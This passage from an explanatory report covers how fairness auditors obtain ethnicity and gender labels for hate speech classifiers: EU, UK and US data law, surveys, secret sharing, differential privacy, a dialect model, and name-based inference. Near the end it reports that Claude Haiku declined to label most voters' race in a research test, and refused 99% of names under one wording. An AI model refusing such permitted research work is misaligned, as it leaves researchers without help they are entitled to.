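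The company must first consider tests that don't require anyone's ethnicity, such as running the classifier on altered or synthetic posts. These tests can show whether the classifier reacts to certain words or to a dialect, but not how often real Black users have harmless posts removed, because that also depends on what those users write about and how. If the company needs to measure this, it has a good argument that data without ethnicity labels won't be enough.

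Strict necessity also limits how many people it can label. Take the earlier example, with false positive rates of 10% and 20%. With $n$ harmless posts per group, each by a different author, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{n} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{n}}$$

This comes to about 3 points for $n = 1{,}000$ and 1 point for $n = 10{,}000$, so 1,000 authors per group are enough to establish a gap of 10 points. If group B makes up 5% of users, finding 1,000 of them by random sampling means labelling about 20,000 people. That is a large number, but it is easier to defend than labelling millions of accounts.

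If enough users would state their ethnicity voluntarily in a survey, inferring it for people who never agreed looks less necessary. A company that still wanted to infer it would have to explain why the survey would give misleading results or too small a sample.

**Security and access.** Replacing usernames with codes does little to hide who wrote a public post, since anyone who has the text can search for it and find the account. But calculating the false positive rate for each group requires only the group, the correct label and the classifier's prediction. Once annotators have rated the posts and the classifier has run, the company can remove the text from the audit table and restrict access to a few named employees. Data for debiasing is harder to secure, because methods such as adversarial training use the group label together with the text or a vector that represents it.

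**Other parties.** The company can't give the labels to a university, another platform or a civil society group that wants to check the result. If it had bought the classifier, it couldn't send them to the supplier either. It would have to run the audit itself and report the rates. It is less clear whether "other parties" include a contractor who acts only on the company's instructions, such as a cloud host or hired auditor. The GDPR's definition of "third party" excludes such contractors, but Article 4a uses a different phrase. A cautious company would keep the data in-house, or use techniques that let an auditor calculate the rates without seeing the labels.

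The company must delete the ethnicity column once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if the audit finds none. If it needs new data after retraining the classifier, it must justify the processing again. The deletion requirement makes group-specific thresholds very difficult to operate under Article 4a, because they need the labels for as long as the system runs.

The company must document its reasoning on all these points. The GDPR separately requires an impact assessment for large-scale use of special category data, and normally requires the company to inform the people whose data it uses.

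The audit therefore looks lawful if it is small, internal and temporary, but the company has little legal reason to start it. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate, but not separate rates for ethnic groups. The largest platforms must also assess risks to fundamental rights, including from their moderation systems, which might prompt such an audit but does not require one. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) predicts that Article 4a will offer a clearer route for testing recruitment, credit scoring, insurance pricing and healthcare triage.

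### What this means for a published corpus

Article 4a can support private audits, but it bars other parties from accessing the data, so the company can't release its labelled posts as a public dataset for use as a shared benchmark. It can publish error rates for each group if the groups are large enough that nobody can identify a member. Other researchers could read those rates but couldn't recalculate them, look for annotation errors or test another classifier on the same posts.

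Pseudonymisation is unlikely to take a corpus of public posts outside data protection law. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice accepted that pseudonymised data may not be personal data in the hands of a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. But a recipient of public posts can usually find out who wrote them by searching for the text. Paraphrased posts would be harder to trace, but paraphrasing can remove the dialect and spelling that an audit needs to test.

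A corpus built on explicit consent avoids the problem, because the six conditions apply only to processing under Article 4a. Participants can agree to let other researchers receive their posts and demographics. But if a participant withdraws consent, the creators can delete their own copy of the data but can't easily recall copies they have shared.

### Academic dataset builders

University researchers who only publish a dataset gain little from Article 4a, which covers providers and deployers of AI systems and models. The AI Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The researchers must therefore rely on the GDPR and national law for legal authority.

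A public university can often rely on its public task of doing research as its Article 6 basis. For Article 9, it can use explicit consent or the research exception. The exception requires safeguards such as pseudonymisation, and researchers must use data that no longer identify anyone if such data would serve the purpose.

The details vary by country. German federal law allows research on special category data without consent if the research is necessary and the researchers' interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. The researchers must anonymise the data as soon as the project permits. They may publish personal data only with consent, or if publication is indispensable for presenting findings about contemporary events. The Dutch rule requires that the research serve a public interest and that asking for explicit consent be impossible or disproportionately difficult.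 A team that scraped posts by 50,000 strangers might meet the condition on consent, but a team that recruited 500 annotators would not, because it could ask them during recruitment.

These rules make it easier to analyse author ethnicity within a project than to release it. A German team might infer the ethnicity of each author in its dataset, measure the gap between groups and publish the result, but it would struggle to justify publishing the ethnicity labels. A possible compromise under the research exception is a controlled archive, which gives approved researchers access under contract.

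A separate reform of the GDPR may bring further changes. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026) but still has to negotiate with the European Parliament. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council would keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. Equinet and ENNHRI had opposed the Commission's plan to narrow that definition, which could have placed more pseudonymised corpora outside the law.

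The privacy group noyb warns in *AI* (2026) that the Council's text would presume a legitimate interest whenever companies process personal data for AI. That presumption would not by itself lift the Article 9 ban on processing ethnicity data, because legitimate interest is a legal basis under Article 6. EDRi points to another part of the reform, which would allow special category data in AI development where removing it is impossible or disproportionately difficult. This could help developers whose training texts happen to contain sensitive facts, but it is a poor fit for an auditor who deliberately adds such data.

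### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR's special categories after leaving the EU, but has a broader permission for equality monitoring. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation when this is necessary to review equality of opportunity or treatment. This permission applies with or without AI, and has no equivalent of Article 4a's blanket bar on sharing. It suits an audit of false positive rates, but not a threshold that depends on the author's ethnicity, because organisations can't use the data for decisions about a particular person. Anyone can also require an organisation in writing to stop processing their data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes clear that commercial projects can count as scientific research.

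The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 9, and its rules depend on the sector and the state. Federal law requires many mortgage lenders to collect applicants' race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can look for discrimination, but it generally forbids lenders from asking about race for other consumer loans. Some states, including Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut, require consent to process sensitive data such as ethnicity. State privacy laws commonly exempt publicly available information, and some also exempt universities, so an American researcher who labels public posts by inferred race usually faces fewer legal obstacles than a European one.

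American companies may also have less reason to run an audit. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against *disparate impact*, which is harm to a group from a practice that appears to treat everyone alike. A gap in false positive rates between groups is evidence of such harm.

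## The case for asking people

Explicit consent is the simplest legal way to obtain group labels, and it also leads to the most accurate ones, because people can supply the labels themselves. These *self-reported labels* are often the best evidence available of religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. For example, only a woman herself can say whether she is Muslim, though her name or a turn of phrase may suggest it.

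An auditor with self-reported labels can count the errors in each group, but one with inferred labels also needs to know how often the labels are wrong and whether wrong labels tend to coincide with the classifier's mistakes. In the earlier example, two equally large groups had false positive rates of 10% and 20%. If inference put a random fifth of each group's authors in the other group, the measured rates would be 12% and 18%, and the gap would shrink from 10 points to 6. An auditor who knew the error rate of the labels could correct for this, but the usual way to learn it is to ask a sample of people, so even supporters of inference need some self-reported labels.

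### Why companies rarely ask

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 major companies and surveyed another 267. Several interviewees said that ideally they would have demographic information, but few could get it. One team working on automated hiring had built a tool to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and IP addresses, but found it "buggy" and decided not to use it. Other teams had only averages, such as the demographics of a whole school. One interviewee pointed out that a school might use the product only with its gifted or remedial pupils, whose demographics could be quite different. Of the survey respondents who were asked, 70% said that tools for auditing without individual demographics would be very or extremely useful, probably more because they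 seldom have the data than because they prefer to work without it.

Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 practitioners at 26 organisations, mostly technology companies, for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*. Almost all companies that collected their own data had users' gender and age. Few had race, except in employment, healthcare and occasionally finance. A product manager in social media said that at every assessment "people ask, 'Where's race?'" Several participants described hate speech classifiers that flagged every text containing the N-word, regardless of whether the writer was Black. An audit with labels for the writers' race would show how much this harms Black users.

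Many of the obstacles were organisational. Lawyers worried that evidence of a gap would expose the company to lawsuits, and managers worried about how a question on race would look to a public that already distrusted them with data. One consultant doubted that any company would show millions of existing users a pop-up asking for their gender. When one social media team asked its users whether they would share more demographic information, the consensus was no, because they suspected the platform would use the answers to decide what to show them. Healthcare practitioners, one of whom compared giving data to donating blood, had an easier time because treatment often requires the data anyway.

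Legal pressure to run audits doesn't necessarily lead companies to ask people for their demographics. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in the American credit industry, where anti-discrimination law has applied to lenders for about 50 years. All the participants who worked at regulated lenders described a dedicated fair lending unit. But lenders were wary of collecting demographics, which the law restricts outside mortgages. Many therefore inferred race from surname and location, a method that a federal regulator had described in a white paper. The law also covers other characteristics, but one engineer said firms tested mostly for race and sex because that satisfied regulators.

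Lenders often give group data only to compliance staff, who test the models after the developers have built them. Other companies could copy this simple safeguard, but it makes debiasing harder. According to one engineer, developers whose model failed the test would be told to change it, but they could not see the analysis and so didn't know what to change.

### What asking annotators has achieved

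Researchers have had more success asking annotators about themselves. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus contains 135,556 labels that 8,472 crowdworkers gave to 39,565 posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. The workers answered questions about their age, gender, race, religion, sexuality, education, income and political ideology. Roughly 93% stated their sexuality and 95% their religion, so paid participants will answer even sensitive questions. The corpus also labels the groups that the posts target, but these labels come from the annotators' interpretation.

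Two other corpora from 2023 have more carefully chosen annotators. DICES, by Aroyo and colleagues, has more than a hundred safety ratings for each of 350 chatbot conversations, from raters whose gender, age and race are known. POPQUORN, by Pei and Jurgens, has about 45,000 annotations on tasks such as rating offensiveness and politeness. Its 1,484 annotators match the US population in sex, age and race.

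With these labels, researchers can study how an annotator's group affects judgements about particular targets. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, did this with the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They took one group of annotators and one group of targets at a time, such as atheists rating posts about Muslims, and compared the ratings with those that all other annotators gave the same posts. If $O$ is the number of comparisons in which the chosen group saw more hate than the others, $U$ the number in which it saw less, and $N$ the total, then

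$$\text{intensity} = \frac{O - U}{O + U}, \qquad \text{prevalence} = \frac{O + U}{N}.$$

Suppose two groups disagree in 100 of 1,000 comparisons, and the chosen group gives the harsher rating in 80 of those 100. The intensity is 0.6, a strong tendency, but the prevalence is only 0.1, and neither number is evidence of which group is right.

Giorgi and colleagues found statistically significant differences in 900 of 1,950 combinations of annotator and target (46%), using a fairly lenient significance threshold of 0.1. Most of the differences were small. Teenagers and young adults generally saw less hate than other annotators, and older people saw more. Transgender women were more likely than others to see hate in posts about gay, lesbian and bisexual people. For 29 groups, the researchers could test whether members were more sensitive than outsiders to attacks on their own group. Members of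 10 groups saw significantly more hate than outsiders did, and members of six saw significantly less.

They also tested a cheap substitute for asking people. For every label in the corpus, they told a large language model to answer as a person with the demographics of the annotator who gave it. The simulated annotators differed significantly in only 65 of the 1,950 combinations. In the 36 combinations where both people and simulations showed a difference, the two intensities were almost uncorrelated (−0.105). The model, Solar, is small by 2026 standards, and a newer one might do better, but researchers would still need real annotators' answers to check it.

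### Author labels remain rare

None of this work shows whether a classifier treats Black authors worse than white ones. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus contains posts by strangers and no information about their demographics. Vidgen and Derczynski found that the few abuse datasets with full descriptions of their authors consist of texts written for research.

One way to get both real posts and author labels is *data donation*, in which volunteers hand over their own data and answer questions about themselves. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 24% of people shared social media data, such as Twitter data, compared with 6% for health apps. At that rate, a team would have to ask about 4,200 Twitter users to get 1,000 donors. Donation seems better suited to measuring false positive rates, which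 requires only harmless posts, than true positive rates, which requires hateful ones. Most people have little reason to hide harmless posts, but few would volunteer hateful ones along with their race and religion.

### Splitting the answers between two parties

More people might answer if the company never saw their answers. The simplest way to arrange this is to use a *trusted third party*, such as a university. Users tell the university their ethnicity, the company sends the university the classifier's predictions, and the university calculates the error rates. But the university then holds a complete list of users' ethnicities, which it could leak or misuse.

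*Secure multiparty computation* addresses this by splitting each answer into pieces that are meaningless by themselves. In the version He and colleagues describe, $x$ is a person's answer and $r$ is a random number. One party stores $x + r$ and the other stores $x - r$. Adding the pieces cancels $r$ and leaves $2x$.

Suppose six authors have each written one harmless post. Let $x$ be 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. Neither party has the second and third columns of this table.

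| Author | $x$ | $r$ | Company's piece | University's piece | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 | −5 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | −2 | 4 | No |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 8 | −8 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | −7 | −7 | 7 | No |
| 6 | 1 | −4 | −3 | 5 | Yes |

To calculate the false positive rate for group B:

1. The company adds up all its pieces and gets 6. The university gets 2. Together they make 8, and half of that is 4, the number of authors in group B.
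2. Each party adds up its pieces for the four flagged posts. The company gets 15 and the university gets −9. Half of their sum is 3, the number of flagged authors in group B.
3. The false positive rate for group B is 3/4 = 75%. That leaves two authors and one flag for group A, a rate of 50%.

The parties have exchanged only totals, which reveal that three of the four flagged authors belong to group B, but not which three. If all four had belonged to one group, the totals would have revealed each author's group, so a real audit needs far more authors. In this simple version, the company has to tell the university which posts it flagged, but more elaborate protocols avoid that. Real systems also draw their random numbers from a huge range, because with numbers from a small range, an unusually high or low piece reveals something about the answer.

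The method is already used outside AI. He and colleagues give the example of the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which uses it to measure wage gaps by gender and race without any party having to reveal its private data.

It still requires some trust, because the two parties could combine their pieces and recover every answer. In the design that He and colleagues describe, the third party also splits each answer, so it sees the whole answer first. A user's own phone or computer could do the splitting instead. Holstein and colleagues' interviewees thought that even with good encryption, much of the difficulty would be convincing people that it was secure.

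A survey by He and colleagues suggests that people are more willing to share their data if it is split between parties. They asked job seekers in Europe about sharing data for audits of hiring systems, and analysed 795 responses. On a scale from 0 to 100, acceptance averaged 76 for data that was anonymised and encrypted, and 86 if it was also split. Who stored the data mattered more, with acceptance averaging 77 for research centres and 57 for specialised commercial companies. The participants were people who take surveys for money, and they had read an explanation of the method and passed a short test on it, so users who see a pop-up on a social network may be less willing.

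### Adding noise to the results

Exact totals alone can reveal a person's group. If a company repeats an audit after one new user joins, and the count for group B rises from 400 to 401, the company learns that the new user is in group B. To prevent a similar leak, one lender in Black and colleagues' study limited how many times developers could run an automatic bias estimator on their models, so that nobody could work out the underlying demographics by trying 150 variations.

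*Differential privacy* limits such leaks by adding random noise to published results. Shaham, Hajisafi and colleagues, in *Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the standard definition. In its simplest form, a procedure $M$ is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one person's record, and for any set of possible results $S$,

$$P(M(D_1) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D_2) \in S).$$

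A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5, including a person's record can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely. One person changes a count by at most 1, so an auditor can protect a count by adding Laplace noise with scale 1/ε, which has a standard deviation of √2/ε.

The noise doesn't depend on the size of the group, so it distorts small groups' rates more. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14 people. Adding this noise to the number of wrongly flagged authors shifts the false positive rate by about 0.14 points in a group of 10,000, but by 14 points in a group of 100, which is enough to hide the 10-point gap in the earlier example. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) compares the same two group sizes and finds only a tenfold difference, because it assumes that noise shrinks with the square root of the group's size. The difference is a hundredfold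 when noise is added directly to counts.

The noise distorts results only modestly when groups are larger. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two systems that predicted reoffending and health insurance coverage. Noisy counts gave reliable results at ε of about 0.5 or higher with 1,000 people, and at 0.05 or higher with more than 5,000. But these are total sample sizes, and the smaller racial group made up about a fifth of one dataset and two fifths of the other. If a group made up only 5% of a sample of 1,000, noise at ε = 0.5 would shift its rate by nearly 6 percentage points.

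Differential privacy can also harm small groups when developers use it to train a model. *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (2022) cites several studies that found it harmed minority groups to a different degree. It explains that the method has to hide the influence of unusual examples, and that minority groups' data are more likely to be unusual. A company could therefore protect people's labels during debiasing and end up with a model that works worse for the people it meant to help. *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data* (Pujol, Hay and colleagues, 2019) found a related problem in decisions based on census data, such as the allocation of federal funds, where the noise added to protect privacy could affect some groups much more than others under strict privacy settings.

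### People who decline

Privacy techniques don't help with people who refuse to answer. A participant in Andrus and colleagues' study said optional demographic surveys in American finance had extremely low response rates. The institution used the few answers only to check labels it had inferred in other ways.

A low response rate makes an audit less precise, but it doesn't necessarily bias the result. Suppose group B has 1,000 authors, each with one harmless post, and the classifier wrongly flags 200 of those posts. In each row of this table, 300 authors state their group.

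| Who answers in group B | Flagged authors | Other authors | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same share of both | 60 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 20% |
| Fewer flagged authors | 20 of 200 | 280 of 800 | 6.7% |
| More flagged authors | 120 of 200 | 180 of 800 | 40% |

Only the first row gives the true rate. In the second, people whose posts the platform has removed no longer trust it with their data. If half of group A answers, and being flagged doesn't affect who answers, the group's measured rate is the true 10%, and the audit wrongly concludes that the classifier favours group B.

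The company knows which users it flagged, so it can detect that something is wrong. In the second row's scenario, 23% of flagged users answer, compared with 43% of the others. Giving flagged users' answers more weight, the obvious correction, widens the gap in the wrong direction here from 3.3 points to 5.4. Group B's measured rate rises to 11.6% and group A's to 17.0%. The correction fails because it assumes that flagged users in both groups are equally likely to answer.

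Two other remedies are more promising. The company could ask people for their demographic group when they join, before it has moderated any of their posts. It could also pick a random sample of those who declined and try harder to persuade them, for example by offering money. In He and colleagues' survey, acceptance rose from 40 with no payment to 80 with a $5 gift card. But a large payment may put pressure on poorer people, and the GDPR requires that people be free to refuse.

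There is little evidence on which groups would decline more often in an audit of text. Zaccour and colleagues note that disadvantaged groups tend to have more missing data in various domains. But in He and colleagues' survey, non-white participants were more willing than white ones to share data with only basic protection (80 versus 74) and to let a commercial company store it (61 versus 54). Participants were giving opinions about a hypothetical audit, so their answers don't show who would take part in a real one.

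### Surveillance, categories and control

In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) accept that asking people carries the least privacy risk of the available methods and probably gives the most accurate labels. But they argue that collecting demographics can harm the groups it is supposed to help, even if the data never leak.

They warn that fairness can become a reason to expand surveillance. Disadvantaged communities already face more intrusive data collection than others, often in the name of better services, and state agencies increasingly request data from companies. People may also stop sharing information when they learn how an organisation uses it. For example, many Grindr users stopped sharing their HIV status after learning that the dating app had passed it to analytics firms.

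This is a strong argument against asking every user and keeping the answers, but a much weaker one against an audit of perhaps a thousand volunteers per group, with split storage and a fixed deletion date. Volunteers still have to trust the company not to find new uses for the data. Andrus and Villeneuve describe a risk assessment tool for American prisoners that was meant to guide rehabilitation programmes. In March 2020, the authorities began using it to decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic.

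Their next concern is that a form can misrepresent the people who fill it in. It may have no suitable box, or only one box for groups with very different experiences, and a person's identity can change after they answer. A product manager at one company in Andrus and colleagues' study warned that its "custom" gender option did not always mean non-binary, and that its "unknown" category could mean either that users had refused to answer or that they had never provided the information. More detailed options help, but they create smaller groups, which makes the rates less precise and the noise added for privacy more damaging.

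Self-reported race can also be the wrong thing to measure. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that some discrimination depends on how others perceive a person. If human moderators see profile pictures and treat users who look Black more harshly, an audit that uses self-reported race will miss part of the effect. Perceived race matters less for a text classifier, which has no access to the author's appearance. An auditor who wants to know how the classifier affects Black users needs to know who identifies as Black.

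Andrus and Villeneuve also object that the organisation collecting the data usually decides what counts as fair. A platform could choose the fairness measure on which it does best, make a small adjustment and advertise the result, while doing little for the people who supplied the data. Encryption does not prevent this, because it hides people's identities but gives them no say over how the organisation uses their answers. But a platform that infers its users' race instead of asking is just as free to choose its measure, and its users may not know about the audit.

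Andrus and Villeneuve propose giving the people in the dataset control over it. In a *data cooperative*, members pool their data and decide together how others may use it. In a *data trust*, an independent trustee manages the data for them. Either could act as the third party in a split-data audit, and members could help choose the categories and the fairness measure. Andrus and Villeneuve compare this to Indigenous tribes that have led their own data collection and rejected outsiders' definitions of membership, such as "blood quantum", a measure of ancestry.

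They acknowledge that poor people might be more likely to sell their data, and that information about members can help others draw conclusions about people who never joined. They also think cooperatives and trusts are unlikely to form for this purpose unless companies face outside pressure to handle demographic data responsibly, or to address discrimination at all.

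## The case for inferring attributes from names, dialect and text

Most hate speech corpora contain posts by people whom nobody can now contact to ask about their demographics. An auditor can still guess each author's group from what the corpus contains. Researchers who do this accept that many guesses will be wrong, but argue that an imperfect grouping can reveal that a classifier treats some people worse, and that the alternative is usually no audit. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) take this view in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey of methods for incomplete data, writing that inferred groups introduce error but "remain valuable for assessing fairness".

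The arithmetic partly supports them. Random labelling mistakes shrink a gap, as when the 10 points in the earlier example became 6, but on average they don't create one. An auditor who finds a 6-point gap with such labels can therefore conclude that the true gap is probably at least that large. This doesn't hold when the labelling mistakes coincide with the classifier's own, and Wang, Yin and colleagues themselves warn that a weak proxy can make bias look either smaller or larger than it is.

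### The dialect model

Several studies of racial bias in hate speech classifiers take their labels from a model of African American English. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built it from tweets and census data. They considered guessing race from names, but many names on Twitter are obviously not real, so they used location:

1. From an archive of 16 billion tweets sent in 2013, they took the 90 million whose coordinates matched a US census block group, an area with typically 600 to 3,000 residents. They dropped retweets, tweets with links and authors with 1,000 or more followers, to concentrate on casual conversation. This left the 59.2 million tweets from which the tweet benchmark was later drawn.
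2. For each tweet, they looked up what percentage of the block group's residents were non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian. They averaged these figures over all of a user's tweets.
3. They fitted four language models, one for each category. Each is simply a list of how often every word occurs in that category's language.
4. The fitting procedure sorts every word of every tweet into one of the four categories. A category's share of the words in a tweet is its *posterior share* for that tweet.

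Both the word and the neighbourhood influence the sorting. The probability that word $w$, in message $m$ by user $u$, belongs to category $k$ is proportional to

$$\frac{N_{wk} + \beta/V}{N_k + \beta} \times \frac{N_{mk} + \alpha\,\pi_{uk}}{N_m + \alpha}.$$

The first fraction measures how common the word is in category $k$. $N_{wk}$ is the number of times the procedure has so far assigned this word to the category, $N_k$ is the total number of words in the category, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\beta$ is a smoothing constant. The second fraction combines the other words in the tweet with the user's neighbourhood. $N_m$ is the number of other words, $N_{mk}$ is how many of them are currently in category $k$, and $\pi_{uk}$ is the category's share of the neighbourhood. Blodgett and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, so the neighbourhood counts for as much as ten words, about the length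 of an average tweet in their data.

For example, an author whose neighbourhood is 30% Black and 70% white might write a ten-word tweet. Of the first nine words, six are currently assigned to the Black category and three to the white one. The second fraction is (6 + 3)/19 for Black and (3 + 7)/19 for white, so the odds are 9 to 10. If the tenth word is ten times as common in the Black category's language as in the white category's, the odds become 90 to 10, and the word has a 90% probability of belonging to the Black category. The procedure goes through all the words 300 times and averages the last 50 rounds.

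The finished model can also score a tweet with no location by giving the four categories equal starting weights, so it works on a hate speech corpus that contains only text.

Auditors usually turn the shares into labels with a cut-off of 0.80. Blodgett and colleagues selected users with at least 80% of their language in the Black category and less than 5% in the Hispanic and Asian categories combined, and applied the same rule to the white category. The Black group had written 830,000 tweets and the white group 7.3 million, together 14% of the total. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) also required an average of 0.80 but allowed up to 0.10 for Hispanic and Asian combined, which yielded 1.1 million and 14.5 million tweets (26%). *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues,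 2021) used the probabilities directly or gave each tweet its most probable dialect, with no cut-off. Two studies that use the same model can therefore compare rather different sets of people.

### How well dialect stands in for race

There is good evidence that the model detects African American English. Blogdett and colleagues checked 31 spellings that linguists had already linked to the dialect's pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't". Thirty were at least as common in the Black category's language as elsewhere, and 13 were at least 100 times as common. All three grammatical constructions they searched for were also more common in the tweets of Black-aligned users than in those of white-aligned users. The habitual "be" of "I be tripping" appeared 12 times as often, and the other two appeared 14 and 9 times as often.

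All three constructions became more frequent as a tweet's Black share rose, up to a share of 0.7 to 0.8, and then became rarer, perhaps because the highest-scoring tweets are shorter. An auditor who raises the cut-off therefore won't necessarily get a purer sample of the dialect.

The evidence about race is much weaker. Blodgett and colleagues tested the model against known features of the dialect, not against users' own statements of their race. They call the census figures a "rough proxy" for the likely demographics of an author and their neighbourhood. Users' Black shares correlate with those figures at about 0.8, but this is not an independent test, because the model starts from the same figures and the researchers chose how closely it should follow them. The researchers also point out that not all African Americans speak African American English and not all its speakers are African American.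 Davidson and colleagues therefore call the tweets "black-aligned" and avoid describing them all as written by Black people.

In a later study, *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection*, Ahmed, Vidgen and Hale (2021) wanted to compare false positive rates for African-American and other users in a dataset of 4,972 Twitter accounts that annotators had marked as hateful or normal. The dataset had no race labels, so they ran the dialect model on the tweets they could obtain and averaged the scores for each user. The average was above 0.8 for 168 users. A manual check removed 32 of them (19%), leaving 136.

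That is a fairly high error rate for a cut-off meant to give confident labels, and it covers only one kind of error. Ahmed and colleagues checked only the users the model had selected, so we can't tell from the result how many African-American users it missed. The check also relied on somebody's judgement about each user rather than the user's own answer. The remaining group is small, and annotators had marked only eight of the 136 as hateful, so an audit could estimate a false positive rate for this group but hardly a true positive rate.

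The model is of little use for other minorities. An early version with only two categories, Black and everything else, put Spanish words in the Black category. With four categories, the model put Spanish and other foreign languages in the "Asian" one. The shares of language it assigned to that category correlated with the Asian population of users' neighbourhoods at only 0.29, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the other three categories. Blodgett and colleagues were also unsure what kind of language the Hispanic category represented, and restricted their later analysis to Black- and white-aligned language. Because the model relies on vocabulary from 2013 and US census data, it would also need new tests before anyone used it on recent slang or on Black British users.

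The best defence of the dialect model is probably that dialect can matter in its own right. A text classifier receives the text but not the author's race. Wang, Yin and colleagues note that dialect may be the most important category when auditing toxicity classifiers, although a legal audit could require groups based on protected attributes. If the auditor wants to know whether the classifier penalises a way of writing, evidence from spelling and grammar is the right kind to validate the dialect model. The lack of evidence about race becomes a problem when the auditor reports the result as a difference between Black and white people.

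### Names

Names are useful for inferring attributes in datasets that include people's real names, such as biographies, job applications and loan files. The simplest tool for inferring gender is a list of first names, each paired with the sex most often recorded for it at birth. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, labelled users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, by matching their display names to records of babies in England and Wales from 1996 onward. Such a list will be less accurate for older users and users from other countries, and is no use for people who use a pseudonym.

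Even a perfect list of names and genders makes mistakes when men and women share a name. If 60% of the people with a name are women, labelling everyone with that name female is wrong for 40% of them. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested several tools on 10,000 Chinese given names in Latin letters, deliberately including a high proportion of ambiguous ones. The best possible accuracy for individuals was 79.7%. Genderize.io, a service based on first-name counts from many countries, labelled 79% of the names and chose the majority gender for 70% of those. In a mostly Western sample of political scientists, it agreed with a human coder on 97% of the people it labelled.

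Pipal and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 19,924 scholars who reported their own identities. The most accurate tool misgendered 43% of the Chinese women, and every tool misclassified all 139 non-binary respondents.

For race, the standard method in the United States is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG). It starts from a census table of the racial make-up of each surname and updates it with the person's location. For race $r$, surname $s$ and district $g$, Bayes' rule gives

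$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r')}.$$

The term $P(g \mid r)$ is the share of the country's people of race $r$ who live in the district. The formula assumes that, within each race, people with this surname are as likely as anyone else to live there.

Nationally, 60% of people with the invented surname Ashdown are white, 35% are Black and 5% belong to other groups. One Ashdown lives in a district with many Black residents.

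| Race | Share of Ashdowns | District's residents per 100,000 people of that race nationally | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 | 2 | 1.2 | 14.3% |
| Black | 0.35 | 20 | 7.0 | 83.3% |
| Other | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 | 2.4% |

Based on the surname alone, this person is probably white, but adding the district raises the probability of being Black to 83%. If the same person lived in a district that was home to 10 of every 100,000 white people, 2 of every 100,000 Black people and 4 of every 100,000 others, the products would be 6.0, 0.7 and 0.2, and the probability of being Black would fall to 10%.

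BISG tends to classify Black people who live in mostly white areas as white. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) reports that it systematically misclassifies minorities in wealthier neighbourhoods as white. An audit that relies on BISG will therefore underrepresent better-off Black people in its Black group.

Pipal and colleagues tested several tools that infer race against North Carolina's voter file, which records the race that voters state themselves. They sampled 5,000 voters each from the white, Black and Hispanic groups, and 2,998 Asian voters. The tools included pyethnicity (a neural network trained on voter files) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (a small language model from Anthropic).

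| Method | Input | Voters labelled | Correct among voters labelled | Correct among Black voters labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census surname table | Surname | 99.9% | 63.5% | 16.7% |
| BISG | Surname and census tract | 99.6% | 74.1% | 62.8% |
| pyethnicity | Full name | 100% | 78.5% | 64.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Full name and country | 50.5% | 89.3% | 67.2% |

These figures describe a sample with groups of roughly equal size, so accuracy in the general population would differ. They still show how much BISG depends on location. Without location data, the surname table labelled 82% of Black voters as white.

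Haiku's high accuracy is partly misleading because it excludes the voters Haiku declined to label, who made up half of all voters and three quarters of Black voters. Haiku correctly labelled only 16.8% of all Black voters, about the same as the surname table. On the voters that both Haiku and pyethnicity labelled, pyethnicity was slightly more accurate (90.0% against 89.3%). Small changes in the request also had a large effect on how many voters Haiku labelled. Adding the voter's county, which should help, cut the share from 54% to 31%, and with one wording Haiku refused to label 99% of names.

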